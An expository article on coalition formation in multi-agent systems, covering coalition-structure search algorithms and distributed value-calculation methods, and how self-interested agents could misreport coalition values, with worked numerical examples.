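# Misreported coalition values and truthful mechanisms when self-interested agents share the calculation

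## What are coalition values, and why do agents share the work of calculating them?

Researchers in multi-agent systems have long studied coalition formation, in which independent agents, such as companies, people or the software that acts for them, divide into groups whose members work together. Delivery companies can form coalitions to share trips, buyers to obtain bulk discounts, and sensors to cover an area better than each could alone. Before the agents can choose a division, someone has to work out each possible group's coalition value, which is what the group would earn. There are so many possible groups that it makes sense for the agents to share this work. However, an agent that cares only about its own earnings may report false figures for the groups assigned to it. Game theorists and computer scientists have looked for rules, payments and checks that would make honest reporting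 the better choice.

### Values, structures and payoffs

The standard model is the characteristic function game. *Computational Coalition Formation*, by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, defines it as a finite set of agents and a function $v$ that assigns a number $v(C)$ to every group of agents, or coalition, $C$. This number is the coalition value, the total payoff that the members can earn by working together and then divide among themselves. In one example, three children with 3, 4 and 5 dollars want to pool their money to buy ice cream, which comes in packs of 500 grams for 7 dollars, 750 grams for 9 dollars and 1,000 grams for 11 dollars. No child can afford a pack alone, so each has a value of 0. The children with 4 and 5 dollars have a joint value of 750 grams, and all three together have a value of 1,000 grams.

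The model assumes that a coalition earns the same whatever the other agents do. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) point out in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees* that this is not always true, because outsiders may use up a resource that the coalition needs or happen to do part of its work. They think that many real problems still fit the assumption, and most research on the subject adopts it.

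A coalition structure divides all the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. Its value is the sum of the values of its coalitions. Three agents can form seven coalitions and five coalition structures, few enough to list in full.

Suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 1 alone. The coalition {1,2} is worth 8, {1,3} is worth 6, {2,3} is worth 10, and all three together are worth 8. The agents also need a rule for dividing what a coalition earns. Here they use an equal-gain split, which gives each member its solo value plus an equal share of the coalition's gain over its members' combined solo values. The coalition {2,3} earns 7 more than the 3 that its members could earn separately, so agent 2 receives 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 and agent 3 receives 1 + 3.5 = 4.5.

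| Coalition structure | Total value | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| {1}, {2,3} | 11 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| {2}, {1,3} | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| {3}, {1,2} | 9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 8 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 |

If everyone is honest, the agents form {1},{2,3}, with a total value of 11. Agents 2 and 3 earn more in this structure than in any other. Agent 1 earns only its solo value of 1, and would earn more in any structure where it had a partner.

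For coalitions of two, the equal-gain split gives the same payoffs as the Shapley value, the best-known fairness rule, which pays each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could join. With three members the two rules can differ. Agreeing on a rule in advance matters because, if the agents in this example bargained freely over payoffs, some group could always gain by leaving. To prevent this, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} would need joint payoffs of at least 8, 6 and 10, which add up to 24. Each agent belongs to two of the pairs, so the three agents' individual payoffs would have to total at least 12, but the best structure yields only 11. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core.

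*Algorithms for Coalition Formation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rahwan's doctoral thesis (2007), divides coalition formation into three stages. The agents calculate the coalition values, then search for the best coalition structure, then distribute the payoffs. In practice, the stages affect one another. Sandholm and colleagues note that the coalition an agent would like to join depends on what it expects to receive there. An agent that calculates values in the first stage can already foresee its payoff in the last.

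### Searching for the best structure

With $n$ agents there are $2^n - 1$ possible coalitions. That makes 7 for three agents and 33,554,431 for 25. The number of coalition structures grows much faster still. Sandholm and colleagues count them by adding one agent at a time. A newcomer can either join one of the existing coalitions or start its own, so the number $Z(n,i)$ of structures with exactly $i$ coalitions satisfies

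$$Z(n,i) = i\,Z(n-1,i) + Z(n-1,i-1).$$

Summing over $i$ gives 5 structures for three agents and about 4.6 × 10^18 for 25.

Merging two coalitions can reduce their total value. In the three-agent example, the full group earns 8, while {1} and {2,3} earn 11 between them. Coordination takes time and communication, a large group's planning problem may be too hard to solve well, and competition law may penalise a merger. Much of classical game theory assumes that merging never reduces total value, on the grounds that the members of a merged coalition can always go on doing what they did before. The search would then be trivial, since the agents could all work together.

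The agents also cannot save effort by ignoring some coalitions, because even one omitted coalition could be valuable enough to leave the best remaining structure arbitrarily far below the optimum. Sandholm and colleagues proved that a search must include every coalition's value at least once to guarantee a result within any finite factor of the optimum. With $n$ agents, the smallest search that does this examines the full group and every division into two coalitions, which makes $2^{n-1}$ structures, and it guarantees only that the best structure found is worth at least $1/n$ of the optimum.

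Finding the best structure is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of agents. But one can do much better than checking every structure. The survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, in *Coalition Structure Generation*, describes a dynamic program, a method that solves small cases first and reuses the answers. Let $f(C)$ be the highest total value that the members of $C$ can reach, whether they stay together or split up. For a single agent, $f(C) = v(C)$. For a larger coalition,

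$$f(C) = \max\Big(v(C),\ \max_{C' \cup C'' = C}\big(f(C') + f(C'')\big)\Big),$$

where $C'$ and $C''$ run over all the ways of splitting $C$ into two non-empty parts. In the example, each pair earns more together than apart, so $f$ is 8, 6 and 10 for the three pairs. For the full group the method compares 8 with 1 + 10, 2 + 6 and 1 + 8, and picks 11.

The dynamic program takes $(3^n - 1)/2$ steps, which is $O(3^n)$. For 25 agents that is about 4.2 × 10^11 steps, about eleven million times fewer than the number of structures. Later versions skip redundant splits, and hybrid algorithms combine the dynamic program with a search that discards families of structures once it is clear that none of them can be the best.

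Two hybrids, ODP-IP and BOSS, were the fastest exact methods until *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) introduced the SEFAR algorithm. SEFAR works out in advance which coalition sizes are worth splitting and divides the search among parallel processes. In the worst case, it takes 1.0 seconds for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, while the best pure dynamic program takes 2.2 and 19.8 seconds. In tests on nine ways of generating random values, SEFAR was mostly faster than the two hybrids or about level with them, although ODP-IP was faster on one. Its worst-case running time still grows as $O(3^n)$.

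That rate is no longer a barrier in theory. The inner step of the dynamic program, which finds the best way to split every set in two, is known in computer science as min-sum subset convolution when the aim is to minimize rather than maximize. *Truly Sub-$3^n$ Min-Sum Subset Convolution and Join Ordering* (Stoian, 2026) showed how to carry it out for whole-number inputs in expected time proportional to about $2.9987^n$, using an algorithm developed with the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra. Stoian had conjectured in 2024 that no such improvement was possible. The paper applies the result to database queries and does not discuss coalitions, but the improvement carries over if one reverses the signs of the values. It makes no practical difference at the sizes discussed here, because for 25 agents the smaller base saves about one per cent of the time and the method's overheads would add far more.

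An older method has an even better growth rate, $O(2^n)$, but it encodes the values in numbers with hundreds or thousands of digits. Rahwan and colleagues estimate that it would take several months for 15 agents, a case that an ordinary dynamic program solves in a hundredth of a second.

### Dividing up the calculation

All of these algorithms start from a finished table of coalition values. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) describes the classical problem this way, with the values fixed and known before the search begins. Filling in the table can be the harder part. In a delivery problem, for example, a coalition's value depends on the best routes for its pooled trucks and parcels, and those routes are hard to find. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) studies games in which every coalition must solve an optimisation problem with whole-number choices.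 In these games, deciding whether a coalition can reach a given value is NP-complete, even if the coalition has only one member.

*An algorithm for distributing coalitional value calculations among cooperating agents* (Rahwan and Jennings, 2007) gives the main reasons for sharing the work. If one agent calculates everything, the others' computers stand idle, and the whole system fails if that agent fails. The values must also be recalculated whenever new tasks arrive or resources run out. A good way of sharing the work should need no central organiser and few messages. It should cover every coalition, preferably only once, keep all the agents equally busy, and use little memory. Memory is a real constraint because a plain list of all the coalitions of 40 agents would fill 5,120 gigabytes.

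The only earlier method they found is a negotiation process in *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998). Each agent starts with a list of all the coalitions it could belong to. It contacts another agent, commits to calculating the values of some of the coalitions that contain them both, and tells the other agent which ones, so that the other can cross them off its own list. The agents keep contacting one another until their lists are empty. This method can duplicate work because two agents who agree on a division of labour do not inform the rest, so a third agent that belongs to the same coalitions may calculate their values again.

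Rahwan and Jennings replaced the negotiation with an algorithm called DCVC (for "distributing coalitional value calculations"). It lets each agent compute its own calculation share, the set of coalitions whose values it has to calculate and report, without exchanging any messages. The basic version works as follows.

The agents first sort themselves by their unique identifiers. They all arrive at the same order, so each agent knows its position. They then divide up the coalitions one size at a time, because larger coalitions usually take longer to evaluate, and giving each agent an equal number of each size keeps their work roughly equal. The agents share an agreed order for listing the coalitions of each size. With six agents, the list of triples would start with {4,5,6} and end with {1,2,3}.

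Each agent finds the block size by dividing the length of the list by the number of agents and rounding down. There are 20 triples, so each of the six agents takes three. The agent in position $i$ takes the block that ends at entry number $i$ times the block size, so agent 3 takes entries 7, 8 and 9.

Agent 3 can find these entries by counting, without the list. The lowest-numbered member is 4 in one triple, 3 in three triples and 2 in six, so entry 9 must begin with 2. Repeating the count for the other two places gives {2,3,5}. A simple rule then leads from each coalition to the one before it, first {2,3,6} and then {2,4,5}, so the agent never has to hold more than one coalition in memory.

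Rounding down leaves some coalitions unassigned. To distribute them, all the agents keep track of a pointer, which starts at agent 1. With six agents there are 15 pairs, and three remain after everyone has taken two. Agents 1, 2 and 3 take one each, and the pointer moves to agent 4. The two leftover triples go to agents 4 and 5, the three leftover coalitions of four go to agents 6, 1 and 2, and the full group goes to agent 3. Three agents then calculate 11 values each and three calculate 10. The pointer stays where it is for the next round of calculations, so the extra work evens out over time.

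The 2007 paper adds two refinements. Agents near the front of the order take slightly longer to step from one coalition to the next, so the final version gives each agent two separate blocks from different parts of the list. With 31 agents, this cut the gap between the first and last to finish from 291 milliseconds to 17. If some computers are faster than others, each agent times itself on a standard task and sends the result to the rest, and the agents set their shares in proportion to speed. This variant does need messages, and it depends on agents reporting their speed honestly.

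Rahwan and Jennings compared DCVC with the negotiated method in simulations of 10 to 25 agents. These are the results for 25:

| | DCVC | Shehory and Kraus's method |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant calculations | 0 | 383,229,848 |
| Bytes sent to settle the shares | 0 | 1,146,989,648 |
| Time to settle the shares (seconds) | 0.02 | 108.72 |
| Memory per agent (bytes) | 4 | 67,108,864 |
| Gap between largest and smallest share | 1 | 85,817 |

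There are only 33,554,431 values to find, so the negotiating agents calculated each one more than twelve times on average. Negotiation avoided less than one per cent of the 385,875,969 redundant calculations that would have occurred if each agent had simply calculated the value of every coalition it belonged to.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to Shehory and Kraus, because they designed their method for coalitions of limited size, while the test allowed any size, and the outcome depends on the order in which the agents contact one another. But the duplication arises because agents do not hear about agreements between others, and DCVC's design avoids it. The figure of zero bytes sent covers only the messages agents use to decide who calculates what. They still have to report their results to whoever runs the search.

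Rahwan and Jennings assume cooperative agents, meaning that "they carry out their share of computations, and they report the results truthfully". They acknowledge that selfish agents might skip some of the work or lie about the results, and they leave the design of an enforcement mechanism to future work. DCVC's efficiency increases the need for such a mechanism, because only one agent calculates each value and nobody has a second figure to check it against.

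It then matters which agent calculates which value, and the versions of DCVC differ on this. In the original 2005 version, described in *Distributing Coalitional Value Calculations among Cooperative Agents*, Rahwan and Jennings treat the smallest and largest coalitions as special cases. Each agent calculates its own solo value and the value of the coalition of everyone but itself, and the pointer determines which agent calculates the value of the full group. In the three-agent example, agent 1 receives {1}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}, agent 2 receives {2} and {1,3}, and agent 3 receives {3} and {1,2}. The formulas of the final 2007 version would give agent 1 the coalition {1,2} instead of {2,3}. The example follows the 2005 rule from here on. Under that rule, the other agents learn the value of {2,3} only from agent 1, the only agent that loses if that coalition forms.

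## How can an agent gain by understating a rival coalition's value?

If everyone is honest, agent 1 ends up alone and earns 1. Suppose it reports the value of {2,3} as 7 instead of 10, and all the other reports are true. The structure {1},{2,3} then appears to be worth 8 rather than 11, so the search returns {3},{1,2}, which is worth 9 and pairs agent 1 with agent 2.

| | Honest report | {2,3} reported as 7 | Change |
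|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 3.5 | +2.5 |
| Agent 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | −1 |
| Agent 3 | 4.5 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | −2 |

For agent 1, {2,3} is a rival coalition, meaning that agent 1 does not belong to it and would be hurt if it formed. An agent that cared only about the total value would have no reason to understate the value of {2,3}.

### When an understatement pays

Let $R$ be the rival coalition. Let $V_R$ be the total value of the best structure that contains $R$, and $V_{-R}$ the total value of the best structure that does not. If an agent understates $R$ by an amount $d$, every structure containing $R$ appears to be worth $d$ less, and all the others look the same as before. When $R$ would otherwise have formed, the lie therefore changes the outcome if

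$$d > V_R - V_{-R}.$$

In the example the gap is 11 − 9 = 2, so reporting any value below 8 for $R$ works, while reporting exactly 8 produces a tie. The liar must also earn more in the best structure without $R$ than in the best structure with it, as Agent 1 does (3.5 rather than 1).

Once the understatement exceeds the gap, making it larger doesn't change which structure forms. The agents as a group lose exactly the gap. If {2,3} were really worth 1,000, agent 1 could still report 7, and the agents would get 9 out of a possible 1,001. The liar's own gain depends on the payoff rule, and here it is 2.5 in both cases.

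Agent 1 does not need to know how large the gap is. Agents 2 and 3 calculate the values of {1,3} and {1,2}, so agent 1 may not have seen those values when it makes its own report, but it can report 0 for {2,3}. If the others are honest, this cannot leave agent 1 worse off. It earns only its solo value when {2,3} forms, and under the equal-gain split no agent in the best structure earns less than its solo value, because breaking up a coalition worth less than its members' combined solo values would raise the total.

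The same arithmetic applies when an agent understates the value of a coalition it belongs to, hoping for a better place in another. Payne and Riley (2026) warn in *From Necklaces to Coalitions* that agents can do this even if they calculate only the values of their own coalitions.

### How a false value enters the search

The condition above holds for every exact algorithm that runs to the end, because each returns the best structure for the values it receives. In the dynamic program, for example, the false 7 replaces the true value of {2,3}, and the final step compares 8 with 1 + 7, 2 + 6 and 1 + 8. Algorithms that rely on bounds use the false value in more places, which matters if the agents stop the search early.

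*An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) describes the IP algorithm. IP stands for "integer partition", because the algorithm groups coalition structures by the sizes of their coalitions. Four agents have five size patterns: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. With 24 agents there are 1,575 patterns, compared with about 4.4 × 10^17 structures.

The algorithm first reads through all the reported values. In doing so, it finds the best structure among those with one coalition, those with two, and the one in which everybody is alone. It also records the highest value, $max_s$, among the coalitions of each size $s$. For every other pattern $G$ it then calculates an upper bound,

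$$MAX_G = \sum_s G(s)\, max_s,$$

where $G(s)$ is the number of coalitions of size $s$ in the pattern. The algorithm discards any pattern whose bound is no higher than the best total found so far, and it searches the rest in order, starting with the highest bound. Within a pattern it builds structures one coalition at a time. It abandons a partial structure if the value so far, plus the highest values for the sizes still to come, falls short of the best total.

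In Rahwan's tests with 21 agents, these shortcuts usually let the algorithm confirm the optimum after searching 0.0000019% of the structures. It rejected the rest based on a few maxima, without adding up the values of the coalitions in each structure.

A false value can therefore affect a whole pattern, including structures that do not contain the misreported coalition. If {2,3} is the most valuable pair, understating its value lowers $max_2$, but never below the value of the second-best pair. The bound of a pattern with five pairs then falls by five times the drop in $max_2$.

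Adding a fourth agent to the example shows how this affects a search that stops early. Agent 4 is worth 1 alone, {3,4} is worth 3, and {1,4} and {2,4} are worth 0. Every group of three or four agents is worth 8. The best structure is {1},{4},{2,3}, worth 12. After reading the values, the algorithm has found {1,2},{3,4}, worth 11, and only the pattern 2+1+1 remains. The bound for that pattern is 10 + 2 + 2 = 14, so the optimum could be up to 14/11 (about 1.27) times the value found so far.

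Suppose the agents have agreed to stop once this ratio is 1.25 or less, and agent 1 again reports the value of {2,3}. If it reports honestly, the search continues and finds the optimum. If it reports 9.75, the bound drops to 13.75, the ratio falls to exactly 1.25, and the search ends with agent 1 in {1,2}. Agent 1 only has to understate the value by 0.25, whereas in a complete search it would have to understate it by more than 1. With a limit of 1.3, agent 1 would not need to lie at all, because the agents would stop at {1,2},{3,4} even if it reported honestly.

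A time limit has a similar effect. When a pattern's bound falls, the pattern moves back in the queue, and time may run out before the algorithm reaches it.

The lie also undermines the quality guarantee, which holds only for the reported values. A value reported far too low weakens the guarantee almost as much as a missing one. In the three-agent example, the algorithm would certify a total of 9 as optimal when the true optimum is 11.

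*A Distributed Algorithm for Anytime Coalition Structure Generation* (Michalak, Sroka and colleagues, 2010) combines DCVC with IP so that agents share the search as well as the calculation. Payne and Riley explain that the agents compile maximum and average values for coalitions of each size during and after the calculation stage. One agent's false figure can therefore enter the statistics that guide everyone's search. The system also filters coalitions, so one with an understated value might be dropped early.

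Agents that share the search can also lie about what they have found. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) points out that a self-interested agent will look for structures that give it a high payoff, whatever their total value, so the payoff rule affects which structure it wants to report. The paper proposes that a randomly chosen agent repeat another agent's part of the search, with a penalty for any agent caught lying. This would not catch agent 1 understating the value of {2,3}, because anyone who repeated the search with the false value would reach the same answer.

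### Gaining through payoff division

Payne and Riley note that an agent might misreport to influence the division of payoffs as well as the search. This is possible because many payoff rules depend partly on coalitions that never form.

The equal-gain split depends on solo values, so an agent that understates a rival coalition's value can gain more by also overstating its own solo value. Suppose agent 1 reports {2,3} as 3 and its own solo value as 5 instead of 1. The search still returns {3},{1,2}, but agent 1 now receives 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, and agent 2 only 2.5. Overstating its solo value alone would not help agent 1, because the agents would then form {1},{2,3} and agent 1 would get only the 1 it can actually earn.

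An agent can gain from a false report even if it does not change which coalitions form. Suppose the full group is worth 15.5 instead of 8, so all three agents work together whether or not agent 1 understates the value of {2,3}. If they want a division in the core, where no group could earn more by leaving, agents 2 and 3 must together receive at least the reported value of {2,3}, and agent 1 can receive at most the rest. An honest report of 10 limits agent 1 to 5.5, while a report of 7 raises the limit to 8.5. This does not guarantee agent 1 a larger payoff, because the core also contains divisions that give it less, but it lowers the total that agents 2 and 3 can insist on from 10 to 7.

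With the Shapley value, agent 1 is certain to gain. Its payoff is

$$\tfrac13 v(\{1\}) + \tfrac16\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big] + \tfrac16\big[v(\{1,3\})-v(\{3\})\big] + \tfrac13\big[v(\{1,2,3\})-v(\{2,3\})\big].$$

The last term covers the two joining orders, out of six, in which agent 1 comes last. Understating {2,3} by one unit raises agent 1's apparent contribution by one unit in both orders, and so raises its average by one third. Honest reports give the three agents 4, 6.5 and 5, but if agent 1 reports {2,3} as 7 instead of 10, they receive 5, 6 and 4.5. A report below 5.5 would leave agents 2 and 3 with less than the 10 they could earn by leaving together, though they could not see this from the reported values.

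*Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) gives the formula for any number of agents. It implies that understating the value of a coalition of $s$ agents by one unit raises an outsider's payoff by $s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$. With 25 agents, the gain is 1/25 of a unit if the coalition contains all the other agents, but only about 1/68,000,000 if it has 12 members. The 2005 version of DCVC has each agent calculate the value of the coalition of all the others.

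Conitzer and Sandholm studied whether computational difficulty could protect payoff division from manipulation. They considered schemes with a single joining order that pay each agent what it adds on arrival. An agent that can influence the order will look for the most profitable position. In an example where the full group is worth 15.5, agent 1 adds 1 if it joins first, 5 if directly after agent 3, 5.5 if last, and 6 if directly after agent 2.

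This choice becomes much harder with many agents. Conitzer and Sandholm describe games in which a coalition's value is the sum of its results on separate issues, such as tasks. They proved that deciding whether an agent can reach a given contribution is NP-complete, even if each issue concerns only three agents. Deciding whether any group would gain by rejecting a proposed division is also NP-complete. They suggest that an unstable division might last because nobody can find a group that would gain by leaving.

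These are worst-case results, as Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge. Small cases are easy, and rules of thumb may work well in large ones. For example, an agent whose skills complement the others' will usually want to join late. In a convex game, where an agent adds at least as much to a coalition as to any smaller one inside it, joining last is always best.

These results offer little protection against false values because they take the values as given. Agent 1 can tell that understating {2,3} will raise its Shapley value without comparing joining orders. The difficulty of finding a group that ought to leave could even help a liar, since the false value hides such a group from anyone who looks for it.

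### Understating, overstating and not calculating

In *Distributing Coalition Value Calculations to Coalition Members*, Riley, Atkinson and colleagues (2015) mention the opposite lie, in which an agent benefits by "artificially increasing the value" of a coalition it calculates. In the original three-agent example, agent 1 also calculates the value of the full group, which is 8. If it reports 12, the full group forms but still earns only 8, and an equal-gain split of that 8 gives agent 1 a payoff of 2.33.

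An agent might also skip the calculation. Payne and Riley argue that a rational agent has no reason to calculate the value of a coalition it does not belong to, whether or not it intends to lie. If the others treat a missing value as 0, agent 1 avoids the work and still ends up in {1,2}.

| What agent 1 does | Structure that forms | Agent 1's payoff | Total | What the others can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
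| Reports honestly | {1},{2,3} | 1 | 11 | All earnings match the reports |
| Reports {2,3} as 7 | {3},{1,2} | 3.5 | 9 | All earnings match the reports |
| Reports {1,2,3} as 12 | {1,2,3} | 2.33 | 8 | The group earns 4 less than agent 1 reported |
| Reports no value for {2,3} | {3},{1,2} | 3.5 | 9 | One value is missing |

The understatement is the hardest of these to detect. The coalition {2,3} never forms, so nobody sees what it would have earned. The coalition {1,2} earns 8 and agent 3 earns 1, as reported. When agent 1 overstates the full group's value, the shortfall appears as soon as the group starts work, and everyone knows who supplied the figure. If the values are uncertain, agent 1 might blame bad luck, but that excuse becomes less believable with each shortfall.

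A missing value is also obvious, but agent 1 can fill the gap with an invented low number. This understates the value of {2,3} and saves agent 1 the work of calculating it.

Overstating is not always easy to detect, however, because it comes to light only if the overstated coalition forms. If the full group is worth 15.5 and forms anyway, overstating the value of {1,2} by 3 would raise agent 1's Shapley value by 0.5 and would never show up in the agents' earnings.

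Understating a coalition's value is not always safe. Agents 2 and 3 know something about their own abilities and may find a value of 7 suspicious. They earn 5.5 between them under the lie instead of 10, so they have good reason to repeat the calculation. Coalitions also break up and re-form as new tasks arrive. If {2,3} forms in a later round and earns 10 from similar work, the earlier report will look odd.

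### When lying fails or backfires

In a complete search, understating a coalition's value by less than the gap does not change the chosen structure. Understating the value of a coalition that would not have formed anyway does not change it either, but may still affect the payoffs.

With more than three agents, when an agent understates one rival coalition's value, another rival coalition may take its place. If {1,4} were worth 5 and {2,3,4} were worth 13 in the four-agent example, honest agents would form {1,4},{2,3}, with a total of 15, and agent 1 would get 2.5. Agent 1 would get 3.5 in a coalition with agent 2, so it might be tempted to understate the value of {2,3}. But the best structure without {2,3} is {1},{2,3,4}, which is worth 14 and leaves agent 1 with only 1. Agent 1 would have to understate the value of {2,3,4} as well, and it can work this out only if it has a fair idea of the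 other values.

The other agents can lie too. If each of the three agents in the original example reports 0 for the pair it does not belong to, the full group forms, with a total of 8, and agents 1, 2 and 3 receive 2.33, 3.33 and 2.33. Agent 1 still does better than if everyone were honest, but not as well as when it was the only liar. Agents 2 and 3 do much worse than if everyone were honest, yet neither can gain by switching to the truth while the others keep lying. For example, if agent 3 reported the value of {1,2} correctly, that pair would form and agent 3 would be left with 1.

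The papers that first raised the problem say very little about these incentives. Rahwan and Jennings left the remedy to future work, and they do not say which values a selfish agent would misreport or how the payoff rule affects the temptation. Riley and colleagues put deception outside the scope of their paper, and Payne and Riley still describe the design of a truthful mechanism for sharing these calculations as an open problem. Rahwan's thesis sketches the idea of giving agents only coalitions that they do not belong to, on the grounds that they would then have less reason to lie. But agent 1 does not belong to {2,3} and can still gain by understating that coalition's value.

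## Should agents calculate the coalitions they belong to, or those they do not?

Rahwan suggests having each agent calculate the values of only those coalitions it does not belong to, while Riley and colleagues assign each agent only coalitions it does belong to. Both hope to weaken the motive to lie, but each proposal prevents only some lies.

Either way, the agent calculating a coalition's value must be able to work out what other agents would earn. Riley (2015), in *Decentralised Coalition Formation Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, assumes that the formula for a coalition's value is the same for every agent and that its inputs are public. If only a coalition's members knew some inputs, an outsider could not calculate its value.

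### Calculating only other agents' coalitions

Rahwan's thesis raises the idea of having non-members calculate a coalition's value in one sentence of its list of future work. The idea has some appeal because an agent earns nothing from a coalition it is not in, and so may seem to have no stake in that coalition's value.

With three agents, however, the proposal allows only one agent to calculate each pair's value. Agent 1 is the only agent outside {2,3}, so it has to calculate the value of this rival coalition and can understate it, as it could under the 2005 version of DCVC. In larger groups, the same problem affects every coalition that contains all the agents but one, because only the excluded agent may calculate its value. The coalition of all the agents has no outsiders, so the proposal needs an exception for it.

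The proposal stops agents from overstating their own solo values, since another agent now calculates them, but that agent may have its own reasons to lie. Suppose agent 1 calculates the values of {2} and {2,3}. If it reports {2,3} as 7 and {2} as 0, the agents form {3},{1,2}, and the equal-gain split treats agent 2 as if it were worth nothing alone. Agent 1 then receives 4.5 and agent 2 receives 3.5. If agent 1 had reported {2} truthfully, it would have received 3.5 and agent 2 would have received 4.5.

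If agent 1 calculates the value of {3} instead of {2}, it can report agent 3's solo value as 4 instead of 1 and does not need to lie about {2,3}. The structure {3},{1,2} then appears to be worth 12, which beats 11, and agent 1 gets its 3.5. Agents 2 and 3 probably know what they can earn alone, so they would notice either lie. But with more agents, the same trick works with larger coalitions, whose values are harder to guess. An agent can promote the coalition it wants to join by overstating the value of the coalitions that would form alongside it.

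### Calculating only one's own coalitions

The first argument for having agents calculate the values of coalitions they could join is that they have a reason to make the effort, because the result helps them judge whether joining is worthwhile. Payne and Riley illustrate this with VBFR, a method designed with electricity consumers who form groups to get a discount in mind.

In VBFR, each coalition's lowest-numbered member calculates its value. This is simple and needs no messages, but it divides the work very unevenly if any group of agents can form a coalition. With six agents, agents 1 to 6 calculate 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 values, respectively. With 25 agents, agent 1 would calculate 16,777,216 values and agent 25 only one.

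Riley and colleagues designed the distributed coalition generation algorithm, or DCG, to keep the members-only rule while dividing the work evenly. If the agents stand in a circle in numerical order, a coalition can be described by the gaps between its members. With six agents, agent 1 comes after agent 6. Starting from agent 3, the coalition {1,3,6} has two agents between 3 and 6, none between 6 and 1, and one between 1 and 3. This list of gaps, ⟨2,0,1⟩, is called an increment array. For a coalition of $s$ agents out of $n$, the gaps add up to $n-s$, the number of agents left out.

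To divide the three-agent coalitions among six agents, DCG needs arrays of three numbers that add up to 3. The possible sums are 3, 2+1 and 1+1+1, and filling the spare places with zeros gives the arrays ⟨3,0,0⟩, ⟨2,1,0⟩, ⟨2,0,1⟩ and ⟨1,1,1⟩. Any other order of the same numbers is a rotation of one of these four and produces the same coalitions. For example, agent 6 would use ⟨1,2,0⟩, a rotation of ⟨2,0,1⟩, to produce {6,2,5}, which agent 2 already gets from ⟨2,0,1⟩.

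Each agent applies the arrays starting from itself, so it belongs to every coalition it produces. For example, agent 2, using ⟨2,0,1⟩, skips two agents to reach agent 5, then skips none to reach agent 6, and so takes {2,5,6}.

An array that repeats a pattern, such as ⟨1,1,1⟩, needs special treatment, because several agents would produce the same coalition from it. If the shortest repeating pattern has length $\pi$, only

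$$r = \frac{n\pi}{s}$$

agents should use the array. Here $r$ is 6 × 1 / 3 = 2, since the array can produce only {1,3,5} and {2,4,6}. A pointer like the one in DCVC decides which two agents take them. Agents 1, 2 and 3 have already taken an extra pair each, so the next in line are agents 4 and 5.

| Agent | ⟨3,0,0⟩ | ⟨2,1,0⟩ | ⟨2,0,1⟩ | ⟨1,1,1⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,5,6 | 1,4,6 | 1,4,5 | |
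| 2 | 2,6,1 | 2,5,1 | 2,5,6 | |
| 3 | 3,1,2 | 3,6,2 | 3,6,1 | |
| 4 | 4,2,3 | 4,1,3 | 4,1,2 | 4,6,2 |
| 5 | 5,3,4 | 5,2,4 | 5,2,3 | 5,1,3 |
| 6 | 6,4,5 | 6,3,5 | 6,3,4 | |

All 20 coalitions appear exactly once. Over all sizes, three of the agents calculate 11 values each and three calculate 10. These are the same loads as under DCVC, but DCVC assigns the coalitions differently. In the DCVC shares that Riley lists for six agents, the agent calculating a coalition's value belongs to that coalition in only 25 of 63 cases. Random assignment would give about 32. For each of the six coalitions of five agents, the one agent outside the coalition calculates its value.

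Riley and colleagues compare DCG with three earlier methods:

| | Shehory and Kraus's method | DCVC | VBFR | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no messages to settle the shares | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roughly equal shares | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each value calculated only once | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal shares take equal work to list | No | No | No | Yes |
| Every calculator is a member | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

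The members-only rule takes some extra time because finding the arrays is slower than stepping through DCVC's lists. With five agents, Riley counts 65 candidate arrays, of which only 7 are needed. In Riley's tests with 25 agents, DCG was slower than letting every agent calculate all of its own coalitions when each value took only $s$ multiplications. When each value took $s^2$, DCG needed about 1 second and the simpler approach 3.5 seconds. At $2^s$, DCG needed about 4 seconds and the simpler approach about 10½ minutes.

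The last comparison probably makes DCG look better than it is. If a coalition of size $s$ takes $2^s$ multiplications, all the coalitions among 25 agents would take about $3^{25}$, or 847 billion, and an equal share would be 34 billion. At the speed implied by the 10½ minutes, one agent would need nearly 40 seconds for its share. Riley reports only about 0.1 seconds for DCVC, whose shares are the same size, so the short times cannot include all of the work.

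Payne and Riley's N-DCA, the successor to DCG, is a better guide to the computation required. It treats each coalition as a necklace with one bead per agent, black for members and white for the rest. Two necklaces that differ only by a rotation correspond to the same increment array, so the agents can use a fast, well-known method for listing necklaces instead of testing candidates. In tests with up to 25 agents, DCVC was still about 2 to 5.8 times faster, but the gap became negligible when calculating each value took a realistic amount of time. N-DCA also used about a third of DCVC's working memory.

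### How a member can gain by overstating

With three agents, DCG needs only one array, ⟨1,0⟩, for the pairs. This array assigns {1,3} to agent 1, {1,2} to agent 2 and {2,3} to agent 3. Each agent also calculates its own solo value, and agent 1 calculates the value of the full group. Agent 1 can no longer understate the value of {2,3}, because agent 3 now calculates it. Agent 3 has no reason to understate that value, since it earns more in {2,3} than in any other coalition.

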